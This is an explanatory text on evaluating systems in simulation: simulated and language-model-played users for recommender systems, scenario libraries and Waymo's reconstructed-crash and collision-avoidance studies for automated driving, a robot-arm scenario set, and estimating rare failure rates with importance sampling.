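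Some simulated users can be unrealistic. *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* (2021) argues that realistic users are at least as hard to model as good recommenders are to build, and proposes test users designed to probe extreme cases. A test user for a food recommender might always pick the least nutritious dish on the page. The team can then see whether the recommender soon offers that user only such dishes, which is useful to know even if no real person eats that way.

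### What the early simulations found

Chaney and colleagues simulated communities of 100 users whose tastes never changed, with ten new items arriving at each step. Each user scored an item by multiplying its value, as far as the user knew it, by $n^{-0.8}$, where $n$ was the item's place in the list, and picked the item with the highest score. An item in tenth place had to seem more than six times as valuable as the top item to be picked over it.

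In one version, they trained each recommender once. In another, they retrained it at every step on all the clicks so far, which closes the feedback loop. They found that the loop made the simulated users' behaviour more alike without making them better off, and that the users who lost most were those whose behaviour had become most like others'. Because tastes were fixed, the simulation could not show whether recommenders change what people like.

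Krauth and colleagues let tastes change in one of their six simulated environments. They scored 11 recommenders on a recorded dataset from each environment, then ran them with that environment's simulated users. Scores on the recorded data predicted the average rating that users gave, but past a certain point, better scores came with little improvement in ratings. The agreement may well be weaker in practice, because both sets of scores came from simulations and the recorded ratings were a uniform random sample, without the bias that an earlier recommender leaves in real logs.

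Their most interesting result came from a recommender that showed everyone the items with the highest average ratings. Its recorded score was close to that of random picks, and it did no better than random picks when users' tastes were fixed. It earned much higher ratings when tastes could change. By the end of the run, it had raised the average liking for two topics from about 3 to above 4.5. A team that tracked only ratings would count this as an improvement, although the recommender had changed users' tastes instead of learning them.

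### When one line of code reverses the result

That result depends on the rule that exposure increases liking. If Krauth and colleagues had assumed only that users get bored, the popular items would presumably have lost their appeal. A simulator can reveal surprising consequences of its rules, but running it is not evidence that the rules describe real people.

The choice of measure can matter just as much. Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Simulation as Experiment*, tried to reproduce the findings of Chaney and colleagues, and needed months to reproduce those and another study's, although both papers described their methods in detail. Chaney and colleagues had measured how alike two people's behaviour was by the *Jaccard similarity* of the sets of items, $A$ and $B$, that they had chosen:

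$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

Two people who each chose ten items, five of them in common, would score $5/15$, or 0.33. The measure of homogenisation is the average score over many pairs, compared with the average under an ideal recommender with access to everyone's true tastes.

Chaney and colleagues paired each person with the one whose tastes the algorithm estimated to be most similar, so the pairs changed whenever the algorithm retrained. Winecoff and colleagues at first paired people by their true tastes. This difference of one line among hundreds reversed the main finding for two kinds of recommender. With pairs based on the algorithm's estimates, every recommender made people more alike than the ideal one did. With pairs based on true tastes, matrix factorisation (which infers tastes from patterns in past choices) and content filtering (which matches items by their attributes)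 made them less alike.

Both definitions are reasonable. But an algorithm that rates two people as similar tends to show them the same items, so some of the overlap measured with the original pairing probably comes from the pairing itself.

Winecoff and colleagues found the same problem in four simulations of "filter bubbles", in which people see an ever narrower range of content. Two studies attributed the narrowing to the algorithms, and two to users' own preferences and behaviour. The studies measured different things, such as how far one person's choices move from step to step or how much two people's choices overlap. In one of the four, recommendations kept each person's range from narrowing but made people more alike, so a paper could have reported either result as the effect on filter bubbles.

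Whether unrealistic rules are a flaw depends on what the simulation is for. Winecoff and colleagues defend Thomas Schelling's model of segregated neighbourhoods, which showed that a single preference among residents was enough to produce segregation. The model offered a possible explanation without imitating any real city. They contrast it with a physical model of San Francisco Bay, which US Army engineers built in the 1950s to test a proposed dam and calibrated with measurements from the bay. Testing a recommender before release is more like testing the dam, so the simulator also needs to be calibrated with measurements.

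Winecoff and colleagues also call for shared measures and open code. *T-RECS* (2021) describes a simulation tool from the same effort. The tool includes a version of the Chaney experiment, so other researchers can change one assumption without rebuilding the rest.

### Users played by language models

Newer simulators use a language model to play each user. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (Lin, Deldjoo and colleagues, 2026) surveys papers on recommenders that use language-model agents. The share of these papers in which the agent plays the user rose from 13.3% in 2024 to 24.7% in 2025. The survey lists the calibration of simulated users as an unresolved problem.

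Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *RecUserSim*, describe a typical design for recommenders that hold a conversation, which they used in developing a food assistant for Huawei:

1. A program draws a profile at random, with the person's circumstances, preferences and manner of speaking. A language model then fixes contradictions, such as a dislike of spicy food combined with a love of Sichuan cooking.
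2. A memory stores the profile and the conversation so far. If the recommender suggests something outside the known preferences that would suit the person, the memory adds it as a new preference.
3. The language model rates the recommender's last reply for its language, its choice of action and the quality of any recommendation. It writes its reasons before each score.
4. It then picks one or more of five actions, such as asking about the price, clarifying a preference or ending the conversation.
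5. Finally, it writes the user's reply, and another step adjusts the length and formality to fit the profile.

Chen and colleagues found that the ratings were highly consistent when different language models played the user. But this compares simulated users only with each other, and language models may share the same mistaken idea of how people order dinner.

Randomly drawn profiles are varied, but as a group they may not match the users of a real service. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) instead creates one simulated user for each real user, based on that person's history before the test period.

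A written profile may also have little influence on what the model does. *AlignUSER* (2026) measured how often several models correctly predicted a person's next action:

| Model playing the user | With profile | Without profile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21.5% | 22.1% |
| Claude 3.7 | 10.8% | 10.8% |
| Llama 3.3 | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| AlignUSER | 51.5% | Not reported |

Removing the profile made almost no difference for the three general-purpose models. It improved GPT-4.1's predictions of how the session would end. AlignUSER, designed to match human behaviour, did much better but still got nearly half the actions wrong. However, a simulator can get many individual actions wrong and still get the totals right if the errors cancel out.

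Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable User Simulation for Search and Recommendation Systems*, warn that when a language model simulates a user, it is hard to tell why the simulated user made a choice, or how much the choice depended on the prompt, the model and its settings. They also cite evidence that models respond differently, and sometimes unfairly, depending on a person's language, education or culture. A test could therefore misjudge how well a recommender works for the groups the team has the least data about. They propose recording every input, action and stated reason, and giving real people the same tasks and profiles for comparison. They say a single comparison can help diagnose a fault but can't validate a simulator.

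A simulated user can also give away the answer if its prompt names the film it is supposed to want, and the recommender then gets credit for an easy success. *SimRec* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by giving the simulated user only a description of the current need, while separate software checks whether the recommendation was right. But *SimRec* also trains its recommender on conversations with the simulated user. The recommender could learn to make recommendations that suit the language model instead of people, so it needs to be tested in a different simulator, as does a robot policy trained in a world model.

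Language models don't get bored or run out of time unless the software makes them. *Exploring Recommender System Evaluation* (2026) gives its simulated users a fatigue system, a memory and the ability to look at images. Its experiments ran in a sandbox that imitates an online platform, so they don't show that the simulated users tire at the same rate as people.

### Does a realistic user give the right ranking?

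Developers often defend a simulator by showing that its behaviour looks human. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing*, for example, had GPT-4o rate how human its simulated users seemed. *SIMEVAL-IR* (Zerhoudi, 2026) tested whether such realism helps a simulator rank systems correctly. The study covers search engines, but the same question applies to recommenders.

Zerhoudi compared four simulators on two collections of real search sessions. One clicks according to an item's position and relevance, another works down the list and may stop when satisfied, and a third clicks according to position alone. The fourth, called "LLM-sim", contains no language model but uses rules to imitate how one might search. For each collection, Zerhoudi trained a classifier to tell simulated sessions from real ones. The classifier's AUC is 0.5 if it does no better than chance and 1 if it separates them perfectly, so a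 lower value means a more realistic simulator.

Each simulator then ranked ten artificial search systems, and Zerhoudi compared the order with one based on relevance judgements. The usual measure is *Kendall's tau*, the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Ten systems make 45 pairs. These are the results for the AOL search log:

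| Simulator | Classifier's AUC | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and relevance | 0.910 | 0.82 | 41 of 45 |
| Stops when satisfied | 0.822 | 1.00 | 45 of 45 |
| Position only | 0.919 | 0.07 | 24 of 45 |
| Rules imitating a language model | 0.896 | 0.96 | 44 of 45 |

The first and third simulators were equally easy for the classifier to identify as artificial, yet one ranked the systems well and the other did little better than chance. A simulator that ignores relevance can't be used to distinguish good search engines from bad ones, even if its clicks look natural.

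Over 48 runs, the classifier's score had almost no correlation with ranking accuracy (0.09). The difference between real and simulated click depth (how far down the list people click) correlated more strongly, at −0.43. But the 48 runs are six repeats of eight combinations of simulator and collection, and a correlation of that size across eight independent points would be compatible with no relation. The individual failures are stronger evidence than the correlations. They show that realistic clicks don't guarantee a correct ranking, but not which measure of realism a team should use instead.

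A comparison with real people gave weaker results. Bernard and Balog (2025), in *Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems*, used 467 conversations between people and nine film recommenders, after which the people said whether they were satisfied. They then had two simulated users hold 200 conversations with each recommender, and scored each conversation by the number of accepted recommendations divided by its length. (One of the 18 combinations failed to run.)

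Scores from a simulated user played by a language model correlated with real users' satisfaction at a Kendall's tau of 0.37. An older simulator that follows a rule-based agenda reached only 0.14, and it gave its highest score to the recommender that real people liked least.

In the published scores, the language model's agreement came from correctly putting the two recommenders based on ChatGPT, which were far ahead, above the other seven. Among those seven, it put 9 pairs in the right order and 11 in the wrong order, with one tie, which is no better than chance. Bernard and Balog suggest using this kind of simulated user to compare versions of the same recommender. It did better at that, although the evidence comes from only four pairs.

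### Comparisons with real A/B tests

An A/B test is a better reference than a user study, because its users are real customers. *AlignUSER* and *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* both compare their simulators with 55 past A/B tests on a large food recommendation platform. They describe the tests in almost identical words, so the two comparisons probably use the same data and aren't independent. The researchers calculated the average number of pages that simulated users visited under each recommendation strategy, then the rank correlation between these averages and the real outcomes.

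This design is close to what a team needs. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* gave its simulated users only information from before each test. The data are proprietary, so the results are unlikely to have been in the language model's training data.

A high correlation across tests could still be misleading if it is calculated from the levels of the outcome rather than the differences between strategies. Suppose each of the 55 tests compares two strategies, and page visits vary much more from test to test than between the two strategies in a test. A simulator that got every level nearly right but picked the wrong winner in all 55 tests could have a rank correlation above 0.999. A team should count how often the simulator picks the right winner, and compare the size of the simulated difference with the real one.

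Page visits are also ambiguous. Someone who visits eight pages may be enjoying the choice or may be unable to find dinner. Even a simulator that predicts page visits perfectly would therefore not show which recommender serves people better.

### Reduce the dependence on assumptions

A team can find out how much a verdict depends on an assumption by changing it, which is called *sensitivity analysis*. In the earlier example, item B started at 8% and lost interest with each exposure, while item C stayed at 6%:

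| Loss of interest per exposure | B's average over 50 exposures | Better item |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0% | B |
| 1% | 6.3% | B |
| 2% | 5.1% | C |
| 4% | 3.5% | C |

The verdict changes at a loss of about 1.2%, so the team only needs to know whether the rate is above or below that value.

The team should also use several simulators with different rules, because changing one number doesn't test the form of the model. Krauth and colleagues found that recommenders showing a wider range of items earned higher ratings in one environment, but found no such relation in another. With only the first simulator, a team might have concluded that variety pleases people in general. They also consider failure in simulation strong evidence against a recommender. That seems right if it fails in several different environments, but a failure in only one may be due to how the simulated people behave. For example,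 one of their neural recommenders did much worse when tastes changed than when they were fixed.

The strongest remedy is to calibrate the simulator to *measured treatment effects*, the differences that past A/B tests found between two versions. A simulator that matches the usual number of clicks under the old recommender may still respond wrongly to a new one. If test $k$ measured a difference $\Delta_k$ with standard error $\sigma_k$, and the simulator with settings $\theta$ predicts $\widehat{\Delta}_k(\theta)$, the team looks for

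$$\theta^*=\arg\min_\theta\sum_k\frac{\big(\widehat{\Delta}_k(\theta)-\Delta_k\big)^2}{\sigma_k^2}.$$

A company with past tests should fit the simulator's settings on some of them and check its predictions on the others. Simulation also has uses that depend less on exact predictions. *Simulations in Recommender Systems* (Bernardi, Batra and Bruscantini, 2021), a paper from the travel company Booking.com, argues that simulation speeds up development by helping engineers understand the current system and estimate the effects of changes. A company with few past tests can still use simulation this way.

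Even a model that fits past tests well has been checked only on what those tests measured. Suppose a past test showed B ten times to each person. B's average click rate would be 7.6% if interest falls by 1% with each exposure and 7.3% if it falls by 2%. Telling these apart takes a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points, which requires roughly 70,000 independent showings of B. If interest falls by 2%, C looks like the better choice over 50 exposures. But if it stops falling after the fifteenth exposure, B averages 6.3% and is the better choice. Both assumptions fit the ten-exposure test equally well, so the team has to look in its logs for people who saw B more often than that, or show it that often to a small group.

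## Assemble the scenarios

A team needs to choose which scenarios to run before it can test a model in simulation. For a car or a robot, each scenario is a written record detailed enough for a second engineer to repeat the test and reach the same verdict.

Wagner, Groh and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Cross-Verification and Use of Simulation in the Assessment of Automated Driving*, drove a prototype car at 100 km/h while another car cut in from the left and then braked. A full record for a similar test might look like this:

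| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Map | Straight motorway, two lanes each way, each 3.5 m wide; map version 12 |
| Weather and light | Dry road, overcast, midday |
| Actors | Test car; one other car, 4.5 m long |
| Starting states | Test car in the right lane at 28 m/s; other car in the left lane at 24 m/s, 45 m ahead |
| Behaviour | When the gap falls to 25 m, the other car moves into the right lane over 3 s, then brakes at 6 m/s² until it reaches 10 m/s |
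| End of run | First contact, or 15 s |
| Pass criteria | No contact; test car stays on the road and is still moving at the end |
| Exposure weight | 0.4 per 10,000 km, for all cut-ins at under 30 m followed by hard braking |

If the test car starts braking at 3 m/s² one second into the lane change, and brakes harder when the other car does, the gap never falls below 18 metres. If it ignores the other car until the lane change is complete, then takes half a second to start braking at 6 m/s², it hits the other car at a relative speed of 7 m/s (25 km/h). With a gap of 35 metres at the start of the lane change, both versions would pass, so the test would not distinguish them.

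Wagner and colleagues require a scenario description to be unambiguous and consistent, and to keep every detail that affects the car's behaviour. Recorded drives are often inconsistent because sensors measure position well but calculate speed with a delay. In the researchers' test, the sensors also placed the other car about 1.4 metres farther away than a precise satellite positioning system did. The record should state which positions it uses, since the driving software may behave differently when a simulator supplies the accurate ones.

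### Functional, logical and concrete scenarios

Engineers describe scenarios at three levels of detail. A *functional scenario* is a plain sentence, such as "a car in the next lane cuts in and brakes". A *logical scenario* turns that sentence into parameters with ranges, such as a gap of 10 to 40 metres and a lane change of 2 to 5 seconds. A *concrete scenario* has one value for each parameter, as in the table, so a simulator can run it. The ranges also need care, because if the gap starts at 10 metres, the software will never produce a cut-in at 8 metres.

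Different simulators can run the same scenario if they read the same file format. The most common format for driving is OpenSCENARIO, which the standards body ASAM maintains. A file points to a road map, sets the starting positions and speeds, and then lists events. Each event has a *trigger*, such as the gap falling to 25 metres, and an *action*. In the XML version of the format, the lane change looks like this:

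```xml
<LaneChangeAction>
  <LaneChangeActionDynamics dynamicsShape="sinusoidal"
      value="3" dynamicsDimension="time"/>
  <LaneChangeTarget><AbsoluteTargetLane value="-2"/></LaneChangeTarget>
</LaneChangeAction>
```

Lane −2 is the second lane to the right of the road's centre line. ASAM also publishes a version written as a small programming language, which can describe a whole logical scenario. Teams often keep the pass criteria and exposure weights in a separate database.

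### What each source leaves out

| Source | Over-represents | Under-represents |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet logs | Ordinary driving on the fleet's usual routes and at its usual hours | Severe crashes; places the fleet hasn't been |
| Crash databases | Serious crashes and typical human mistakes | Minor crashes, near misses, and cases that people handle easily but software may not |
| Expert hazard lists | Dangers that are easy to imagine or that have already caused trouble | Odd combinations of ordinary things |
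| Test-track cases | Staged movements on clean, simple layouts | High speeds, trams, crowded streets |
| Variation or generation by a model | Situations close to its examples or inside its chosen ranges | Anything outside them; it may also produce impossible cases |

Most teams combine several sources of scenarios. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo did so. Its engineers first listed combinations of road users, positions, manoeuvres, signals and road features, then removed those that couldn't lead to a conflict, such as two oncoming cars that both turn right. They also considered factors that make a situation harder, such as a steep slope or low sun.

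The engineers then checked the list against national crash databases. These databases often lack details of how people moved before the crash, so the engineers added video from studies of everyday driving and recordings from Waymo's own cars. The recordings also supplied realistic speeds and accelerations. When a test drive later produced a conflict that wasn't in the library, they added a set of scenarios to represent it.

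### Ten billion cut-ins

If a logical scenario has ten parameters and a team tries ten values of each, there are ten billion concrete scenarios to run. At ten seconds per run, with 1,000 running at once, the full set takes more than three years. Kusano and colleagues call this problem "parameter explosion". They divided the scenarios into groups and covered many groups instead of trying every combination within each one.

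Another method is to cover every *pair* of values. If a fault appears whenever dusk and a dark coat occur together, the team needs only one case with both to find it. For ten parameters with ten values each, 121 well-chosen cases include every pair. But if a fault appears only when four particular values occur together, those cases cover at most 1.2% of the 10,000 combinations of values for the four parameters.

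A team with many recordings can also use *clustering*, in which software groups similar events so that the team can test a few from each group. If a team had 60,000 recorded cut-ins in 200 clusters, it might run the most typical event and the two most extreme ones from each cluster. The clusters depend on how the software measures similarity. If it compares only the vehicles' paths, it may group a cut-in by a car with one by a lorry pulling a long trailer.

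The simplest measure of *coverage* is the share of listed cells that the team has tested, where a cell is one combination of ranges. A better one weights each cell $c$ by its exposure $w_c$:

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\sum_{c\,\in\,\text{tested}}w_c}{\sum_{c\,\in\,\text{listed}}w_c}.$$

Neither measure can reveal a missing cell. If nobody listed flooded roads, a scenario set can reach 100% coverage without any water in it.

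A team can use its logs to estimate how often the model will meet situations missing from the list. If the team sorts $n$ recorded encounters into types, and $f_1$ types occur exactly once, the chance that the next encounter belongs to a new type is roughly $f_1/n$, known as the Good–Turing estimate. With 50,000 encounters and 40 types that occur once, it is 0.08%. A fleet of 1,000 cars with 100 encounters each per day would then have about 80 encounters of new types a day. The estimate assumes that driving conditions stay the same, so it won't hold after a move to a snowier city. It also doesn't measure how dangerous the new types are.

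### Exposure weights

A team could estimate the weight in the cut-in record by searching 500,000 km of logs for close cut-ins followed by hard braking. If it finds 20, the rate is 0.4 per 10,000 km, with a 95% interval from about 0.24 to 0.62. The weight applies to the whole range of such events, because a cut-in at exactly 25 metres and 24 m/s will almost never recur.

Weights matter most when a team deliberately runs many difficult cases. Suppose there are 100 cut-ins per 10,000 km, of which 0.4 are the dangerous kind. The car crashes in 5% of simulated dangerous cut-ins and 0.01% of the others. The expected number of crashes per 10,000 km is

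$$0.4\times0.05+99.6\times0.0001\approx0.03.$$

If half of the test runs were dangerous cut-ins and the team ignored the weights, it would estimate 2.5 crashes over the same distance, more than 80 times the correct number.

Exposure also depends on how the car drives. A car that leaves large gaps probably faces more cut-ins than the human drivers in the logs did, so the team should update the weights once it has recordings of its own car.

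### Waymo's reconstructed fatal crashes

Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) used past crashes as scenarios in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*. They collected records of every fatal crash in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. According to Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021), they excluded crashes that Waymo's cars couldn't have encountered, such as those outside its operating area. They reconstructed 72 crashes and simulated each with the Waymo software in place of one of the people involved.

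In 52 runs, the software replaced the *initiator*, the driver whose unexpected action started the conflict. None of these runs ended in a crash. In another 39, it replaced the *responder*, the driver who had to react. It avoided the crash in 82% of these and reduced the risk of serious injury in another 10%. In the remaining 8%, another vehicle hit the car from behind, much as in the original crash.

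The perfect score for initiators is weaker evidence of skill than the responder result because, as Scanlon and colleagues point out, the software avoided those crashes without any urgent manoeuvre. A car that keeps to the speed limit and stops at red lights will not repeat a crash caused by a driver who sped through a red light. The responder result comes from 39 runs, however, so the 95% interval around 82% is about 67% to 92%.

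The choice of scenarios also limits the result. Every case was a crash that people had failed to avoid, so the study couldn't find situations that people handle easily but the software doesn't. Everyone who wrote the study worked for Waymo, which built the simulator and has an obvious interest in a good result. But they collected every fatal crash in one city, which left the company less room to choose favourable cases.

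*Collision avoidance effectiveness*, a later Waymo study, compared the software with a model of an attentive human driver in reconstructed responder crashes, excluding those where another vehicle hit the car from behind. The driver model prevented 84% of the serious-injury risk and the Waymo software 93%. The driver model starts each conflict at the speed and position the Waymo software had reached, which isolates the emergency response. But if the software approaches a junction too fast, the driver model starts too fast as well, so the comparison doesn't penalise that mistake.

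### Waymo's collision avoidance testing

Kusano and colleagues use the same human model, which they call NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), as the pass mark for new software in a much broader set of scenarios. The model is never drunk or distracted, which makes it better than any real driver in that respect. In each scenario, they simulate it braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keep the best of the three outcomes.

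The method tests only conflicts that another road user starts. Most scenarios began as sensor recordings made on a test track, where drivers could act out a conflict at a safe distance. Engineers then changed the recorded positions or speeds to make the conflict urgent. They used dummies for dangerous cases with pedestrians, and used fully simulated sensor data for cases such as high speeds or light rail.

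The software has to do at least as well as the model at avoiding both collisions and likely serious injuries. This applies within each group of similar conflicts, across all vehicles, and across all pedestrians and cyclists, so good results with cars can't make up for bad ones with cyclists. A collision counts as a serious-injury event if the estimated chance of serious injury reaches 5% for a crash between vehicles, 1.5% for a child on foot, or 10% for other pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

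A group also needs scenarios of the right difficulty. If the human model avoids every crash, or none, the scenarios can't distinguish a quick driver from a slow one. The researchers therefore vary the model's reaction time and check whether its failure rate changes by more than chance would explain. If $p_0$ is the failure rate at one reaction time and $\hat p$ is the rate at another over $n$ scenarios, the usual test is

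$$z=\frac{\hat p-p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}.$$

Suppose a slower reaction raises the failure rate from 20% to 30%. With 100 scenarios, $z$ is 2.5, above the usual threshold of 1.96. With 25 scenarios, $z$ is only 1.25, so the group needs more scenarios.

Waymo used the method before it started driverless rides in San Francisco and Phoenix. The scenarios aren't weighted by how often they occur on the road, and Kusano and colleagues say they aren't trying to estimate a crash rate. The test also leaves out further collisions after an evasive manoeuvre, so a car that swerves around a pedestrian and gets hit in the next lane could still pass. Waymo again controlled every part of the comparison, including the reaction time that sets the pass mark, although it used a stricter mark for pedestrians and cyclists than for vehicles.

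### Flooded roads and closed lanes

Real driving exposes cases that a company has missed or mishandled, as Waymo's recalls in 2026 show. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. Waymo recalled the driving systems of 3,791 vehicles. On the day of the incident, it restricted driving in places and weather with a higher risk of flooding, but it was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the report in May.

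A scenario with a flooded road would reveal this fault only if its pass criteria required the car to stop. The car would pass a test that only checked whether it detected the water or slowed down.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes a recall of 3,871 vehicles over how they drive in freeway construction zones. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. According to the filing, the software may have failed to recognise the zone, or it may have wrongly given priority to avoiding other hazards.

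A closure sign may be enough to expose the recognition fault, but the priority fault appears only when a closed lane and another hazard occur together. A team that tested closed lanes and other hazards only separately could miss the priority fault.

Waymo finished updating its software on 29 June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three on 9 November. Waymo said none involved a collision or injury. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and the company then stopped freeway trips across the country. It issued another recall, covering 4,488 vehicles, for which a remedy is still in development.

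The spring filings don't describe what Waymo had simulated. Its scenarios may have omitted these cases, or its simulator may have reproduced them badly. The 2022 study can't settle the question, because Waymo's ride service didn't use freeways then.

### Keep the set useful

A scenario set becomes a worse test as engineers fix the failures it reveals, because the software may learn to pass those cases without improving on similar ones. Choosing the version with the highest score also tends to overstate how well that version performs. Suppose 20 versions all have a true pass rate of 90% and each is tested on 200 scenarios. If their failures are independent, the best version will score about 94% by luck alone.

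To avoid tuning the software to its own tests, teams usually hold back some scenarios that developers never see and run them only before a release. All variants of one incident should go on the same side of the split, because a cut-in at 24 metres is hardly a new test for software tuned on the same cut-in at 25. Once engineers have studied a failure in a held-back scenario, that scenario is no longer unseen and the team needs to replace it.

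Maps go out of date too. If a junction has become a roundabout, an old recording of it can still test whether the car gives way, but its exposure weight no longer applies. Each record should name two maps, one for the simulated road and one for the car's memory. Engineers can then make them differ on purpose, for example by closing a lane on the simulated road that the car's map shows as open.

Real incidents are the best source of new scenarios. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) describes simulating what would have happened if a safety driver had not taken over, which turns an intervention into a test case. A team can learn more from one incident by varying it. *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (具身研习社, 2026), a Chinese commentary on the construction-zone recall, suggests varying the speed, the position of the cones, the behaviour of nearby cars and the type of closure.

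One incident becomes 36 tests when the team combines three cone spacings, two speeds, three kinds of hazard in the open lane, and day or night. The team also needs cases where cones stand on the shoulder and every lane is open, because a car that stops for any cone would pass all 36. According to the commentary, a fix for one fault can make the car overcautious elsewhere.

A fix also needs tests beyond the original incident. In December 2025, Waymo recalled software that could let a car stop for a school bus and then drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still extended, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the update had failed. Most of the violations under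 investigation happened after Waymo said it had installed the update.

### A scenario set for a robot

For the robot arm that puts cups in a rack, a small set could combine these values:

| Part | Values |
|---|---|
| Objects | Eight cups and mugs, one of them clear glass |
| Layouts | Clear table; cluttered table; cup on its side; rack almost full |
| Instructions | "Put the cup in the rack"; "clear the table"; "put the plate in the rack", with no plate present |
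| Lighting | Even light; strong light from a window |

This makes 192 scenarios. With five starting positions for each, the team has 960 runs, which would take about 23 hours at the 86 seconds per trial in the RoboWorld study. The pass criteria change with the instruction. When there is no plate, the robot should leave the cup alone, but a test that only counts cups in the rack would score moving it there as a success. The team can hold back two more mugs with unusual handles. To set the exposure weights, it can photograph real kitchens and see how often people leave cups on their sides.

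## Estimate the rate of rare failures

A good scenario set shows which situations a car can't handle, but deciding whether the car is safe enough also requires estimating how often it fails. In the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to establish its death rate.

In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. If $F$ is the chance of a death in any one mile, the chance of driving $n$ miles without one is $(1-F)^n$. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers could get through a short test by luck. To be 95% confident that the fleet is no worse than they are, the test has to be long enough that this luck would occur at most 5% of the time:

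$$(1-F)^n\le 0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-F)}\approx\frac{3}{F}.$$

With $F=1.09\times10^{-8}$, the fleet must drive 275 million miles (about 440 million km) without a death. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles and 96 deaths. A fleet 20% safer than human drivers would need more than 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that it is safer.

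### What 271 million driverless miles can show

Kalra and Paddock imagined a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph, which would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. At its reported pace of over 4 million miles a week, it passed 275 million in early July.

But those miles included at least one death. The news report *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist died after running into the back of a Waymo car, falling into the road and being hit by another car. The Waymo car may not have been at fault, but the human death rate counts deaths regardless of fault, so a fair comparison has to include this one. If it was the only death, the required distance rises to 435 million miles.

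Waymo says it has driven too few miles for a separate result on deaths. It may not need billions, because the 11-billion-mile figure assumes a small improvement. If the fleet's true death rate were 80% below the national rate, 580 million miles would give Waymo about an 87% chance of showing that its fleet is safer. The right benchmark is also uncertain, since the national rate includes motorways and motorcycles, whereas Waymo's published comparison covers city streets.

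The evidence on less severe crashes is already strong. Waymo counts about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, and estimates that human drivers would have had 58 over the same distance in the same areas. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, made its own comparison with human drivers after removing about a quarter of the reported crashes, for reasons such as the automation being off (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*). It found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile over 50 million miles, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*.

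These results still aren't enough to approve next month's software, because they combine many versions. A new version starts with no miles of its own, and a fault introduced last week would hardly change a total built up over years.

### Random rollouts have the same problem

A simulator can run a new version through millions of scenarios before anyone rides in it, but random sampling is no more efficient in a simulator than on the road. If a failure has probability $p$ and the team runs $N$ independent rollouts, the standard error of the estimated rate, as a share of $p$, is

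$$\frac{\mathrm{SE}}{p}=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{Np}}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{Np}}.$$

Since $Np$ is the expected number of failures, a standard error of 10% of the estimate takes about 100 failures. For a one-in-a-million failure, that means 100 million rollouts. A 95% interval of plus or minus 10% would take nearly four times as many. At ten seconds per rollout, with 1,000 running at once, the 100 million rollouts take 12 days. Generating video for four cameras in every rollout, at the speed of OmniDreams, would take one GB300 processor about 80 years.

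### Importance sampling

In *importance sampling*, testers run dangerous scenarios more often than they occur in reality and give those results less weight to compensate. Recommender teams reweight click logs in the same way, except that the old recommender, rather than a tester, set the sampling probabilities.

Let $P(x)$ be the probability of rollout $x$ in normal operation and $q(x)$ its probability in the test, and let $Y(x)$ be 1 if it ends in failure and 0 otherwise. Multiplying and dividing by $q(x)$ leaves the failure rate unchanged:

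$$p=\sum_x P(x)\,Y(x)=\sum_x q(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{q(x)}\,Y(x).$$

The second sum is an average over the rollouts in the test, so the team can estimate it from them. With weights $W(x)=P(x)/q(x)$, the estimate and its relative error are

$$\hat p=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}W(x_i)\,Y(x_i),\qquad \frac{\mathrm{SE}}{p}=\sqrt{\frac1N\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}_q[W^2Y]}{p^2}-1\right)}.$$

The estimate is right on average as long as $q(x)$ is above zero for every failure that can occur.

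Suppose a mattress is in the lane in 1 of 10,000 scenarios, the car hits it 1% of the time, and nothing else causes a failure. The failure rate $p$ is then one in a million. The team puts a mattress in half of its rollouts, so each rollout with a mattress has a weight of $0.0001/0.5=0.0002$. Then $\mathbb{E}_q[W^2Y]$ is $0.5\times0.01\times0.0002^2$, or $200p^2$. A standard error of 10% of $p$ therefore requires $199/0.1^2$, or about 20,000 rollouts, instead of 100 million. About 10,000 of them contain a mattress and about 100 of those end in failure, so the estimated failure rate is $100\times0.0002/20{,}000$, or one in a million.

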